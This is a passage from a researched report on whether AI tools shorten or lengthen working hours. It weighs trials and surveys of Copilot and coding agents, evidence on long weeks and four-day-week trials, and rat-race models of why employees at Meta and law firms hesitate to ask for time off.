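| Video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |

Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The figures in their column assume that the whole difference between the two halves of the trial came from people who became regular users because they received Copilot. If occasional users also saved time, those figures are somewhat too high. The changes in meetings are too small to distinguish from zero.

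Regular users spent 50 fewer minutes a week on email outside normal hours, a fall of 38%. This is the best evidence that AI can give workers some personal time back without anyone planning it. But Dillon and colleagues did not measure total working hours, so some people may have used that time for other work.

It is also unclear what people did with the time they gained during the day. The researchers call the blocks without email "concentration time", but the software recorded only the absence of email, so a worker could have spent a block working on a report or taking a break. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email threads as before, and the increase in documents they completed was too small to distinguish from zero.

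Meetings stayed the same even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but they need colleagues to agree to shorten a meeting. The median worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Meetings were no shorter for people who had more close colleagues with Copilot, though even in that group an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it.

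Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment and the unflattering result on meetings make the trial more credible than a typical vendor's report. However, the software counted email time from when a person opened a message, so it may have missed time people spent reading Copilot's email summaries elsewhere.

### Longer days in jobs exposed to AI

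Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, report a change in the opposite direction. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps, and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks. From 2022 to 2023, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours and leisure fell by 3.85 hours in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 25th. The increase in work is about 11% of the 35.2 hours that the average person in their data worked.

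ChatGPT seems unlikely to have caused the whole average difference of 3.75 hours a week in its first year. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. Suppose use in 2023 had been 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. Each of those extra users would have had to work 15 more hours a week to account for the difference, unless AI also lengthened the day for people who didn't use it.

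Jiang and colleagues measured each occupation's exposure to AI, not who used it, so anything else that lengthened office workers' days in 2023 would look the same in their data. They left out the technology sector, so the result doesn't directly cover people like Meta's engineers. Their estimates for 2004 to 2023 are more believable. The same gap in exposure, this time to AI in general, was associated with 2.25 extra hours a week across occupations, and with about 1.15 hours after controlling for fixed differences between occupations. Most of the leisure lost over those two decades was time spent on activities such as relaxing and socialising, while screen time barely changed.

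Other American studies of exposure differ even on the direction of its effects. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in the more exposed occupations, with little effect on unemployment. It also describes a study by Dominski and Lee that links rising exposure to shorter hours and lower employment.

The explanation Jiang and colleagues give is more useful than their headline number. They start from a standard model in which an employer can't see effort directly and pays a worker a fixed sum plus a share β of what the worker produces. In its simplest form:

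β = 1 / (1 + rcσ²/p²), and effort = βp/c

Here p is how much a unit of effort produces, c is how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is how much output depends on luck. When luck matters a lot, the employer keeps β low, because a cautious worker would want extra pay for taking the risk.

If all four quantities equal 1, β and effort are both one half. If AI makes effort 10% more productive, effort rises by about 20%, partly because the employer now gains from offering a larger share. If AI monitoring instead halves the role of luck, β rises to two thirds and effort rises by a third, although the worker is no better at the job. Jiang and colleagues found some support for the effect of monitoring. When the pandemic moved office jobs home, hours rose more in jobs that AI could monitor more closely.

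Bargaining power determines how strong the income effect is. If most of the gain goes to the employer or to customers, workers face the extra demands without the extra income that might lead them to work less. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that hours grew more where a few employers dominated local hiring and where firms faced strong competition for customers, which forces them to pass on much of their gain through better products or lower prices. Bosworth, too, wanted the gain to go to Meta's users.

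### How work expands

Work intensification means doing more tasks, or more demanding ones, in the same or longer hours. Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, observed it at an American technology company with about 200 employees between April and December 2025. They spent two days a week on site and conducted about forty interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Their main finding, quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026), was that employees worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so".

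Work expands first in scope, because AI makes it easier to attempt tasks that used to belong to someone else. A designer who can't program might build a rough version of a feature instead of asking an engineer for it. The designer now has an extra task, and the engineer may have to check the result. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents, collected 44 descriptions of work that people had done only because they had an agent, often in unfamiliar code or on tasks they would otherwise have put off. Only one person said the work would have happened anyway. Of the 299 people who answered another question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected came from AI, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

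Work can creep into breaks because AI makes starting a task so easy. Few people would begin a report in the five minutes before a meeting, but they might ask an AI to draft one. They might send a last request before going home and check the answer after dinner. None of this feels like much work at the time, but they get less rest.

Because AI can work on its own for a while, people also run several tasks at once. In the blog post *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, software developer Willison (2026) quotes Ranganathan and Ye's description of employees "manually writing code while AI generated an alternative version". Others ran several agents in parallel or revived long-postponed tasks, partly because they felt they had a "partner". Each agent saves time on its own task, but the person has to keep track of all of them. Willison recognised this from his own work and called the productivity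 boost exhausting.

Heavy use of this kind is still unusual, even at a company that makes agents. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the median OpenAI employee ran Codex, the company's coding agent, for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

Ranganathan and Ye saw how saved time turned into more work, which the surveys could not show. But they studied one small company with no comparison group, so they can't show how much its employees would have worked without AI. A busy year or an ambitious manager could also have increased their work.

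In surveys, developers also report more relief than strain. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents had reduced their mental effort. Yet half of the 203 respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Among the technical staff in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% said agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said agents had raised it. Intensification is common enough to take seriously, but not everyone who uses an agent experiences it.

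### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the CTO of a mid-sized software company went further than Bosworth and told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. No employee of the company was an author, and the study used company records rather than developers' own accounts of how much they had done.

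The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The order itself seems to have mattered little, since output barely moved when the CTO announced the target, then rose as each developer started using AI and used it more. In the researchers' preferred estimate, AI raised a developer's output by about 46%, and the rest of the increase came from company-wide changes.

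| Per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Active weekend days a month | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Developers therefore produced far more without working much longer. He and his colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the gain to extra days worked. Even the small increases in the table are probably overstated, because each additional pull request leaves another timestamp, and someone who used to spend a Sunday evening on one long task may now leave several. But these records show no sign that developers got any time back. They used the time AI saved to do more work.

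Reviewers came under the most pressure. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. They coped mostly by doing less on each one. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work that people stopped doing. The company undid changes no more often than before, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues could not measure how useful the extra code was.

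### Why the results differ

| Study | Workers and period | Tool | Method | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 occupations, to December 2024 | Chatbots | Survey and official records | More tasks, same hours and pay |
| Suh and Oh | Koreans, mid-2025 | Any generative AI | Survey | Longer breaks, no clear link to output |
| Dillon and colleagues | Staff at 66 large firms, 2023–24 | Email and office assistant | Randomised trial | Less email, same meetings |
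| Jiang and colleagues | Americans outside technology, 2022–23 | Not measured | Time diaries | More work, less leisure |
| Ranganathan and Ye | One American technology company, 2025 | Generative AI | Observation and interviews | More tasks over more of the day |
| He and colleagues | One software company, 2024–26 | Coding tools and agents | Company records | Twice the output, slightly longer hours |

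Jiang and colleagues' findings conflict most sharply with Humlum and Vestergaard's, probably in large part because they used different methods. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study compared chatbot users with non-users, while Jiang and colleagues' American study compared occupations, so the Danish result is better evidence about the effect of chatbots themselves. But the Danish study may have missed some extra unpaid work, since an unpaid hour in the evening appears in a time diary and may never reach a payroll record.

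The contrast between the Copilot trial and the technology company has more to do with the tool. There are only so many emails to answer, and answering them faster doesn't usually create a reason to write more, so a worker who finishes early can stop. In software, as Bosworth pointed out, there is nearly always another bug to fix or feature to try. Copilot mostly helped people with something they were already doing, while an agent can keep working when its user is at dinner, which gives the user a reason to check on it.

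The study period matters for the same reason. Most of the evidence that hours stayed flat or evening work fell comes from 2023 and 2024, when people mainly used AI to write and summarise. The studies from 2025 and 2026 include the use of AI agents and show workers taking on much more work, though the two most detailed each cover a single company.

Meta's engineers in July 2026 had more in common with the developers in He and colleagues' study than with Danish accountants. Meta's engineers' working hours aren't public, but they had many more code changes and incidents to deal with. They had therefore probably spent much of the extra time Bosworth wanted for users on writing, checking and repairing code before the employee asked about that time.

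## Whether shorter hours reduce output

In his answer, Bosworth treats an hour off as an hour taken away from Meta's products. This overstates the loss if rested people get more done in their remaining hours. The best evidence suggests that they do when the working week is 50 hours or more, and that the last hours of such a week add little. At around 40 hours, rest alone seems to make up for much less of the lost output. Many companies have moved to a four-day week without an obvious loss of revenue, but they also reorganised their work to do it.

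### The last hours of a long week

Working hours have diminishing returns when each extra hour adds less output than the one before. Tired people work more slowly and make mistakes that someone has to fix later. In a hypothetical example, an engineer finishes one unit of work an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and then slows down. Each hour spent repairing a mistake reduces the following week's output by one unit.

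| Part of the week | Work finished | Later repairs | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 40 hours | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Hours 41 to 50 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Hours 51 to 60 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

If this engineer cuts a 60-hour week to 50, net output rises slightly, from 45 to 46. Cutting from 50 hours to 40 loses six units of work but frees ten hours, which is still a good trade. Going from 40 hours to 32 loses eight units for eight hours, because the engineer wasn't tired yet. How much output a company loses by granting time off therefore depends heavily on how long its people work now and how many hours they can work before they slow down.

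### Shells and telephone calls

Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, looked for that point in data from British munitions factories in the First World War. Some men there worked more than 90 hours a week, and the government set up a committee to advise on hours and fatigue. Its investigators took weekly hours and output from factory records, mostly for 1916. Most of the workers were paid by the piece, so the factories had a reason to count output carefully. Pencavel mainly used 122 weekly averages for four groups, about 210 people in all, with weeks ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours.

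Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, it rose more slowly and peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one. The estimates in soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* imply that a 10% cut in hours reduced output by about 10% in weeks below 49 hours and by only about 2% in longer weeks.

Workers also produced about 10% less in weeks without a Sunday off than in weeks with the same total hours and a free Sunday. Pencavel estimated that they produced slightly more in 48 hours over six days than in 70 hours over seven.

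The 49-hour threshold is approximate. Pencavel chose it partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war, though it also fitted the data better than the alternatives he tried. In a second set of records, on 43 women doing heavy work on shells, he found no slowdown, but most of them worked 45 hours or less. He also notes that the data omit people who were off sick, some perhaps because of long hours, and that workers may have worked through fatigue for the sake of the war. Both would make long weeks look more productive than they are in peacetime.

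*Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) studied 332 people who answered calls for a Dutch mobile phone company between 2008 and 2010. A planning department set each agent's hours from forecasts of customer demand, so agents didn't simply work longer on days when they felt energetic. Comparing the same person across days, the economists found that 1% more time on calls led to about 0.9% more calls handled. Someone who went from five hours of calls to six would handle about 18% more calls instead of 20%.

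Collewet and Sauermann found no threshold, and on longer days customers were slightly less likely to have to call back. However, agents spent an average of only 17.7 hours a week on calls, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of working a 45th hour. The researchers suspect that fatigue would be much stronger in full-time staff. But the fatigue effect disappeared when they counted all the time agents spent at the workplace, including breaks, which is closer to what most people mean by a working day.

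An elasticity here is the percentage change in output for each 1% change in hours. The table uses three elasticities to estimate how much output Meta would lose if it gave people time off and changed nothing else. The middle one, 0.6, is a 1962 guess by the economist Edward Denison, which Pencavel quotes. Denison guessed that cutting a 40-hour week by 10% would reduce output by 6%.

| Basis | Elasticity | Loss from cutting 40 hours to 32 | Loss from three more days off a year |
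| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munitions workers, under 49 hours | 1.0 | 20% | 1.3% |
| Denison's guess | 0.6 | 13% | 0.8% |
| Call-centre agents | 0.9 | 18% | 1.2% |

At the call centre's rate, the extra rest from a 32-hour week would raise hourly output by only about 2%. Hourly output would have to rise by 25% to keep total output the same, so the remaining gain would have to come from AI or better ways of working.

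None of these figures comes from software engineers. A munitions worker repeated one operation all day, and a call agent got the next customer automatically. Engineers decide what to do next, and a bad decision at the end of a long day can waste a week of their colleagues' time. Such mistakes are serious at Meta, where major incidents were already rising. This suggests that fatigue does more harm in engineering than in shell-making. But engineers can save easier tasks for when they are tired, which a call agent can't do. The slowdown might begin at 35 hours for one engineer and at 55 for another.

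Bosworth's 120-hour weeks in Facebook's early years were far longer than any in Pencavel's data. If many of Meta's engineers now work 55 or 60 hours, the munitions records suggest that the company could shorten their weeks with little loss of output. If they work 40, shorter weeks would probably reduce output unless the company also changed something else.

### Trials of a four-day week

The largest study of companies that changed how they worked as well as their hours is Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025), *Work time reduction via a four-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*. It covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. The organisations aimed for 80% of normal hours at full pay for six months. Before starting, they spent about eight weeks redesigning their work, mostly by cutting unnecessary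 meetings and other low-value tasks, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*.

Employees answered questions shortly before the change and again six months later. Their burnout scores fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10, The Jerusalem Post reported. Mental and physical health also improved, though physical health improved the least. The researchers gave the same surveys to staff at 12 companies that had shown interest in a trial but hadn't joined one, and found no improvement.

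People who cut their hours most reported the biggest gains in well-being. But employees also did better if their company had cut hours a lot, even if their own hours fell less, according to Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*. Better sleep, less fatigue and greater "work ability" explained much of the improvement. Work ability, the study's nearest measure of productivity, is a person's own rating of how well they can do their job. The rise is encouraging, since people squeezing five days' work into four might have felt less capable. But someone can also feel more capable after dropping tasks that a customer wanted done.

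The average employee in the trials worked only about five fewer hours a week. For someone who started at 40 hours, that would mean a 35-hour week, and hourly output would have to rise 14% to keep total output the same. The trials are therefore weaker evidence about a 32-hour week than their name suggests. Employees of larger companies were also less likely to reduce their hours, which matters for a company with tens of thousands of staff.

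### Objections and replies

The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the reviewers' criticisms along with the researchers' replies. It had rejected the first version in March 2024, when the study had no comparison group. One reviewer wrote that the improvements might reflect only the passage of time. The researchers then added the 12 comparison companies, whose employees did not know that the surveys were related to a four-day week.

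This was a big improvement, but the comparison group was small and made up of companies that had decided against a trial, not ones a researcher had picked at random. Some may have stayed out because business was going badly, which could also have held back their employees' well-being. Fan and colleagues replied that few employers would accept random assignment. They also noted that some companies joined even though their managers were deeply divided, and that the trials in Britain and Australasia ran in difficult business conditions. They accept that their results probably overestimate the effect at an average company.

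Another reviewer worried that employees might give cheerful answers to keep their extra day off. The researchers answered that people would struggle to remember what they had written six months earlier. They also found that satisfaction with time rose by 2 points out of 10, while satisfaction with finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by 0.5 to 0.8. That difference makes it unlikely that people simply inflated every score, but it doesn't rule out some exaggeration about the free time they most wanted to keep.

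The same reviewer asked whether the benefits would fade. A year after the trials began, every measure of well-being was still above its starting level, although job satisfaction had fallen back slightly. This follow-up covered only organisations that kept the shorter schedule, but more than 90% of those in the trials did, so leaving out the rest can't have changed the results much.

The reorganisation is a harder problem for measuring output, because companies cut meetings and hours at the same time and nobody can tell how much of the result came from rest. Schawbel cites a 40% rise in productivity at Microsoft Japan during a four-day schedule, but the company also limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people. Bosworth could reasonably say that Meta should cancel meetings but still work on Fridays.

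The best answer to Bosworth is that people may be willing to reorganise because they get the free day. Every company already has a reason to get rid of useless meetings, and many never do. An employee who gets Friday off in return has a personal reason to help. This is plausible, and it fits the campaigners' argument that workers will make better use of AI if they share the gain, but the trials did not test it. A proper test would need some companies to reorganise without shortening the week.

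### Revenue and the companies that went back

Fan and colleagues' article did not analyse output across whole companies. The economist Pedro Gomes, who thinks rested people make fewer mistakes, told Scientific American he would like more analysis of productivity. Fan told Dolan that revenue, resignations and sick days had improved in the team's unpublished results, which still needed checking for seasonal effects and longer trends.

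Companies in earlier trials did report their revenue. In one trial with 33 companies and more than 900 workers, revenue at the companies that provided data was 8% higher during the trial, and 38% higher than in the same period a year earlier, according to Schawbel. Fortune (2023) reported that revenue rose by 1.4% on average during a six-month British trial and was 35% higher than in the same months of 2021.

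The two larger figures are close to useless for judging the four-day week because companies were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, prices were rising quickly, and neither figure has a comparison group. The 1.4% is more informative because it is so small. If hours really fell and revenue barely changed, people were probably producing more per hour. But revenue can lag behind work by months, since a customer who signed a contract in spring may keep paying through a less productive autumn.

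Companies' decisions on whether to keep the policy are better evidence, because managers could see how their own business was doing. In the British trial, 92% continued. Schor has since studied more than 245 organisations, and over 90% of those kept the shorter week, according to Sherin Shibu in Entrepreneur. So many would probably not have kept it if their output had collapsed. The wartime munitions committee similarly said it knew of no employer who had shortened hours and wanted to go back. But the companies in the British trial and Schor's research expected a four-day week to work, and taking back time off is unpopular, as Meta found with Meta Days.

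Some employers today have returned to longer hours. Magyar Telekom, Deutsche Telekom's Hungarian company, tested shorter hours with 300 employees for 18 months from June 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that the early benefits wore off and people became less efficient, so the company returned to its old schedule. One failure does not outweigh more than a hundred successes, but this trial lasted six months longer than Fan and colleagues' follow-up, and a slow decline would be easy to miss in a six-month test.

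Safeguard Global, a workforce management company with about 1,000 remote employees, began a four-day week in 2023 and later dropped it. According to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026), some people worked longer days from Monday to Thursday and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays or felt they were falling behind. Such problems can arise when a company cuts a day without cutting enough of the work. Employees now choose their own hours, and the company judges them by results.

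### Employers that exchanged AI gains for time

Convictional, a software startup, moved to a 32-hour week in June 2025 without changing pay, and its chief executive told Axios that AI was the reason. Under Convictional's *Four Day Workweek* (2025), staff work from nine to five, Monday to Thursday, and take turns being on call on Fridays. The company can end the arrangement if productivity falls or clients' needs go unmet. In explaining the decision, Convictional very roughly estimated that new models had gone from 20% to 50% reliable when writing or coding on their own.

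Convictional's deal is a direct alternative to Bosworth's. The company gives up a workday each week, and its staff have a strong reason to make AI work because they lose the day off if output drops. But Convictional set out these terms within weeks of the change, too early to show whether output held up. A small startup can also switch everyone at once, while a team at Meta that takes Fridays off may leave several other teams waiting.

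Slashdot's *Could AI Bring Us Four-Day Workweeks?* quotes a Washington Post article in which other companies say that AI saves them enough time to start or keep a four-day week. *AI has cut daily working time, say 43 per cent of UK bosses* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 43% of British directors in a November 2026 survey by monday.com, a software company, said AI had shortened the working day. By contrast, the Danish payroll records showed no change in hours up to the end of 2024. AI has improved a great deal since then, so hours may have begun to fall. But directors' impressions are much less reliable than records of hours, and companies that sell software have a commercial interest in the answer.

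The most detailed recent results come from a company whose shorter week doesn't seem to have much to do with AI. Brick Media gave its employees Fridays off, and three years later its revenue was up about 160%. *A CEO gave his employees Fridays off* (Lin, 2026) reports that resignations fell from six in 2022 to none so far in 2026. The company limits workloads and hires people to handle extra work. Profit margins stayed flat, so costs grew about as fast as revenue. The figures show that a company can grow quickly on a four-day week if it pays for more staff, but not that anyone produced more per hour.

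### A few extra days off

Meta Days, at three days a year, were a much smaller change than a four-day week, which forces a company to rethink its meetings and deadlines. Three days off a year don't require that, so they are easier to grant but less likely to bring the improvements that may have kept output steady in the trials. They also provide only a fifteenth of the time off, so it would be a mistake to promise Meta the same fall in burnout.

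The closest evidence on single days of rest again comes from the munitions factories. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, examined whether a long week affected the next one and argues that workers who don't get enough time to recover perform worse afterwards. A day off straight after an exhausting product launch could therefore help Meta more than one in a quiet month. But the munitions workers often had either one day of rest a week or none, while Meta's engineers normally have two, so a third is unlikely to help as much.

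A day off removes fresh hours as well as tired ones, whereas going home at six instead of eight removes mostly tired ones. In the munitions records, hourly output rose for the first few hours of a shift and then declined. If Meta cared only about output, it would do better to discourage late evenings than to add days off. Employees may reasonably prefer a whole day off, which they can use to visit family or go away for a long weekend.

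Even if rest brings no benefit, the output lost to three days off a year is so small that it is very hard to measure. Using Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard could only rule out changes in hours larger than 2%. Fan has suggested that very large companies could randomly assign teams to shorter hours, and Meta is big enough to test a four-day week this way. But normal variation in a software team's output would probably hide any effect of three days off a year, good or bad.

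## Who decides how saved time is used

Three days off a year would change Meta's output too little to measure, so output figures can't show whether to grant them. Meta's executives make that decision, and Bosworth told the employee that asking executives for days off at every chance was a poor career strategy. 凤凰网's *AI会让假期增多？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider report, adds that he said he wasn't trying to give the employee a hard time.

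Bosworth's answer is probably sound advice for one ambitious person. But he also helps decide what Meta rewards, so his answer gave everyone else on the call a reason to keep quiet. There are no reports that the employee suffered for asking.

### The rat race

Economists have a model of how such advice can benefit each person who follows it but leave everyone worse off if they all do. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor applied it to large law firms in *Rat Race Redux* (1996). Junior lawyers, called associates, work for a salary and hope to become partners, who share the profits. Sharing gives partners a reason to work less, since one of 50 equal partners who brings in an extra $100,000 keeps only $2,000 of it. Partners therefore want to promote people who will work hard without being pushed. They can't observe that trait directly, but they can see how many hours an associate works. To show they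 have it, associates work longer than they would like.

The idea comes from a 1976 paper by George Akerlof. Rebitzer and Taylor (2010) explain in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* that the employer in his example runs a production line uncomfortably fast so that people less inclined to work hard go elsewhere. The hard workers who stay also find it too fast.

Suppose two engineers compete for one promotion worth $40,000. Each values three extra days off at $3,000, and the company grants them to anyone who asks, but the manager takes asking as a sign of weak commitment. If both ask, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of promotion. If only one asks, that engineer's chance falls to 35%, an average loss of $6,000, and the other gains the same amount. The table shows what one engineer gains or loses compared with when neither asks.

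| | Colleague stays quiet | Colleague asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer stays quiet | $0 | +$6,000 |
| Engineer asks | −$3,000 | +$3,000 |

The engineer does better by staying quiet whether or not the colleague asks. The colleague reasons the same way, so neither asks, although each would be $3,000 better off if both asked.

The Meta employee was in a slightly different position. Bringing back Meta Days would have given about 67,500 people time off, but only the employee who asked risked annoying the CTO, so most people would sensibly wait for someone else to ask. If the question was tongue-in-cheek, as Bosworth suggested, the employee may have thought a joke was the safest way to raise it.

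### What happened in law firms

Landers and colleagues surveyed associates at two large firms on the East Coast. Most said they would like shorter hours with correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut back depended on how long other associates worked. The researchers also found that partners treated long hours as a sign of motivation when deciding on promotions. These findings match the model's predictions, though two firms are a small sample.

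The survey's results are slightly more hopeful than the example above, in which an engineer gains by staying quiet even after a colleague has asked. If people mainly fear standing out, they may be happy to work less once others do, and the hard part is getting enough of them to cut back at the same time.

Other surveys suggest that many lawyers would trade pay for time. In an unscientific *ABA Journal* survey of 2,377 associates, 84.2% said they would take less pay for fewer billable hours, the hours a firm charges to clients, according to Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007). Most would accept a pay cut proportional to the cut in work. In a later survey of young lawyers, reported by BenefitsPRO (2023), 51.5% would trade some pay for more time off, but they still ranked pay as the most important thing about an employer. Lawyers who would accept such a trade may still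 not ask for it, because raising it with a partner could carry risks.

There is less evidence on whether working long hours leads to higher pay. Gicheva (2013), in *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, used surveys that followed people who had registered for the GMAT, a business school entrance test. Among those working more than 47 hours a week, five extra hours were associated with pay growing about 1% a year faster. She found no such link among those working less than 48 hours.

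Three days off a year come to about half an hour a week. If Gicheva's figure applied in proportion, an engineer who works long hours and took those days off would see pay grow about 0.1% a year more slowly. After ten years, the engineer would earn about 1% less, or roughly $1,800 on a $200,000 salary. An engineer who works 40 hours a week would lose nothing. The days off would therefore cost little in pay, and most of the risk Bosworth warned of comes from being known as someone who asks for them.

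Gicheva's result is a correlation, which she explains partly by learning: people who work more hours gain more skill, and those who mind long hours least choose jobs with better prospects. Barlevy and Neal (2016), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer another explanation. The more tasks a new lawyer does, the sooner the firm finds out whether that person would make a good partner. They found that lawyers with about ten years' experience who left the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rose. This fits their explanation well, but it also fits the rat race, since lawyers who are no longer seeking promotion don't need to work long hours to prove themselves.

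*Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, a 2006 draft, found that young lawyers averaged 50.3 hours a week in larger cities and 48.3 in smaller ones, while middle-aged male lawyers worked about the same hours in both. Early-career competition would produce this pattern, but so would big-city clients who give the most urgent work to junior staff. The draft cited only one other paper with evidence of a rat race, by Landers and colleagues.

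These explanations imply different losses for a company that cuts everyone's hours. If long hours are purely a rat race, the company loses little, because much of the extra work was for show. If they build skill or reveal talent, it loses some of that skill or information. The difference hardly matters for a cut of three days a year, because a manager learns almost as much about an engineer in 224 days as in 227.

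### When asking is safe

The model applies only when an employer can't judge people's work directly, rewards depend on seeming committed, and workers would prefer shorter hours. Meta fits only partly, because it isn't a partnership and its managers can see what an engineer ships. But the number of code changes is a poor measure of the work's value, so a manager's impression probably still matters a lot, especially soon after layoffs.

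People whose value is obvious can ask for more. Meta built a human resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", according to TechSpot, and planned to spend some of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers. Someone the tool identified could probably request a month off without harming their career, but the request would be riskier for an engineer whom Meta had just reassigned to writing training puzzles.

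Asking is also safer when the employer openly offers a choice. BenefitsPRO describes a law firm with tracks of 1,600 and 1,900 billable hours a year. An associate who picks the shorter track still reveals a preference for fewer hours, but the firm has already planned for people who want them.

### Why companies wait for one another

Companies can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a job is worth $600 a week more to people than their next-best option. Each hour beyond 40 bothers a keen worker as much as losing $20 and a reluctant worker as much as losing $60. The employer can't tell the two apart at an interview.

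| Hours required | Cost to keen worker | Cost to reluctant worker | Who takes the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | $100 | $300 | Both |
| 51 | $220 | $660 | Keen worker only |

A company that wants only keen workers will require 51 hours, even though those workers would be happier with 45. If it alone drops to 45, reluctant workers from the whole industry will apply, but if every company drops to 45 together, those workers will spread out and no company will get more than its share. Rebitzer and Taylor point out that the trap can persist even when there are few reluctant workers, because they would all apply to the first company to cut its hours.

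Law-firm leaders have made similar arguments. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, a Los Angeles lawyer named Irving, whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year, said that lowering the requirement for all associates would not work because most recruits wanted top pay. He preferred to offer different arrangements. Above the Law quotes Carl Leonard, a former chairman of Morrison & Foerster, as doubting that shorter-hours tracks would work "if you want to have a very successful firm". Both were describing firms that bill by the hour, so they had other reasons to favor long hours.

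Some employers have cut hours alone and done well. Resignations fell at Brick Media, which suggests that shorter hours can also attract and keep good people.

A company may also fear losing customers to rivals that keep working. A common rule removes this fear wherever it applies. If American law gave all technology workers three more days off a year, Meta would not need to worry that Google's American engineers would use those days to get ahead. It could still worry about engineers in China who work for ByteDance, the company that founded TikTok. That would be a serious concern with a 32-hour week, but hardly with three days off a year.

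### Quitting

Employees who want more time can look for an employer that offers it. Orosz says the May layoffs and the forced reassignments set off a "resignation wave" at Meta. He argues that large layoffs prompt the best people to leave, because they have offers elsewhere, and that those who stay increasingly do so only for the money. This is one commentator's account, and it doesn't include a count of resignations.

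Meta's headcount doesn't show whether there was such a wave of resignations. Apart from the layoffs, it fell by about 3,400 between December and June. Ordinary turnover of about 9% a year would explain that if Meta had hired nobody, and the company had planned to close open positions. Most resignations prompted by the May layoffs would appear only in later figures.

Resignations put pressure on a company when it needs the people who leave and knows why they left. An engineer who moves to an AI laboratory for more money gives Meta no reason to offer more vacation. Leaving has also become harder. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that nearly 400,000 technology workers had lost their jobs since 2025. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer of 14 years, told Bansal that people like him used to have several other jobs to go to but no longer do.

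### Organising at Meta

Acting as a group avoids the problem in the two-engineer example, because no single person stands out. On 12 May, Meta employees put up flyers in at least five American offices, asking colleagues to sign a petition against the software that recorded their computer use. The layoffs came about a week later (The Next Web, 2026). By mid-June more than 1,600 people had signed, about 2% of Meta's staff at the end of 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the flyers and the petition both cited the National Labor Relations Act and said it protected workers who organised for better conditions.

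A joint request for more days off would normally have the same protection. The law forbids employers to punish people for acting together in this way, though managers may still think less of them. The law doesn't cover supervisors or require the company to agree.

In London, a Meta employee changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began recruiting with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. Bansal quotes the employee on why colleagues hadn't organised before: "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal, I'll take it." Monitoring and a lack of respect had changed their minds. The employee thought 500 members would be enough for recognition, which would oblige Meta to bargain. Under British law, 500 members, or 10% of Meta's roughly 5,000 British staff, would be enough to apply for recognition, but a union normally also has to show that most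 of the workers want it.

The protests may have helped persuade Meta to loosen the tracking rules in June and then pause the programme. Bansal thinks the pushback had some effect, and the timing is consistent with that, but Meta hasn't said the petition influenced its decision. Meta lost only training data by stopping the tracking, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand for paid time.

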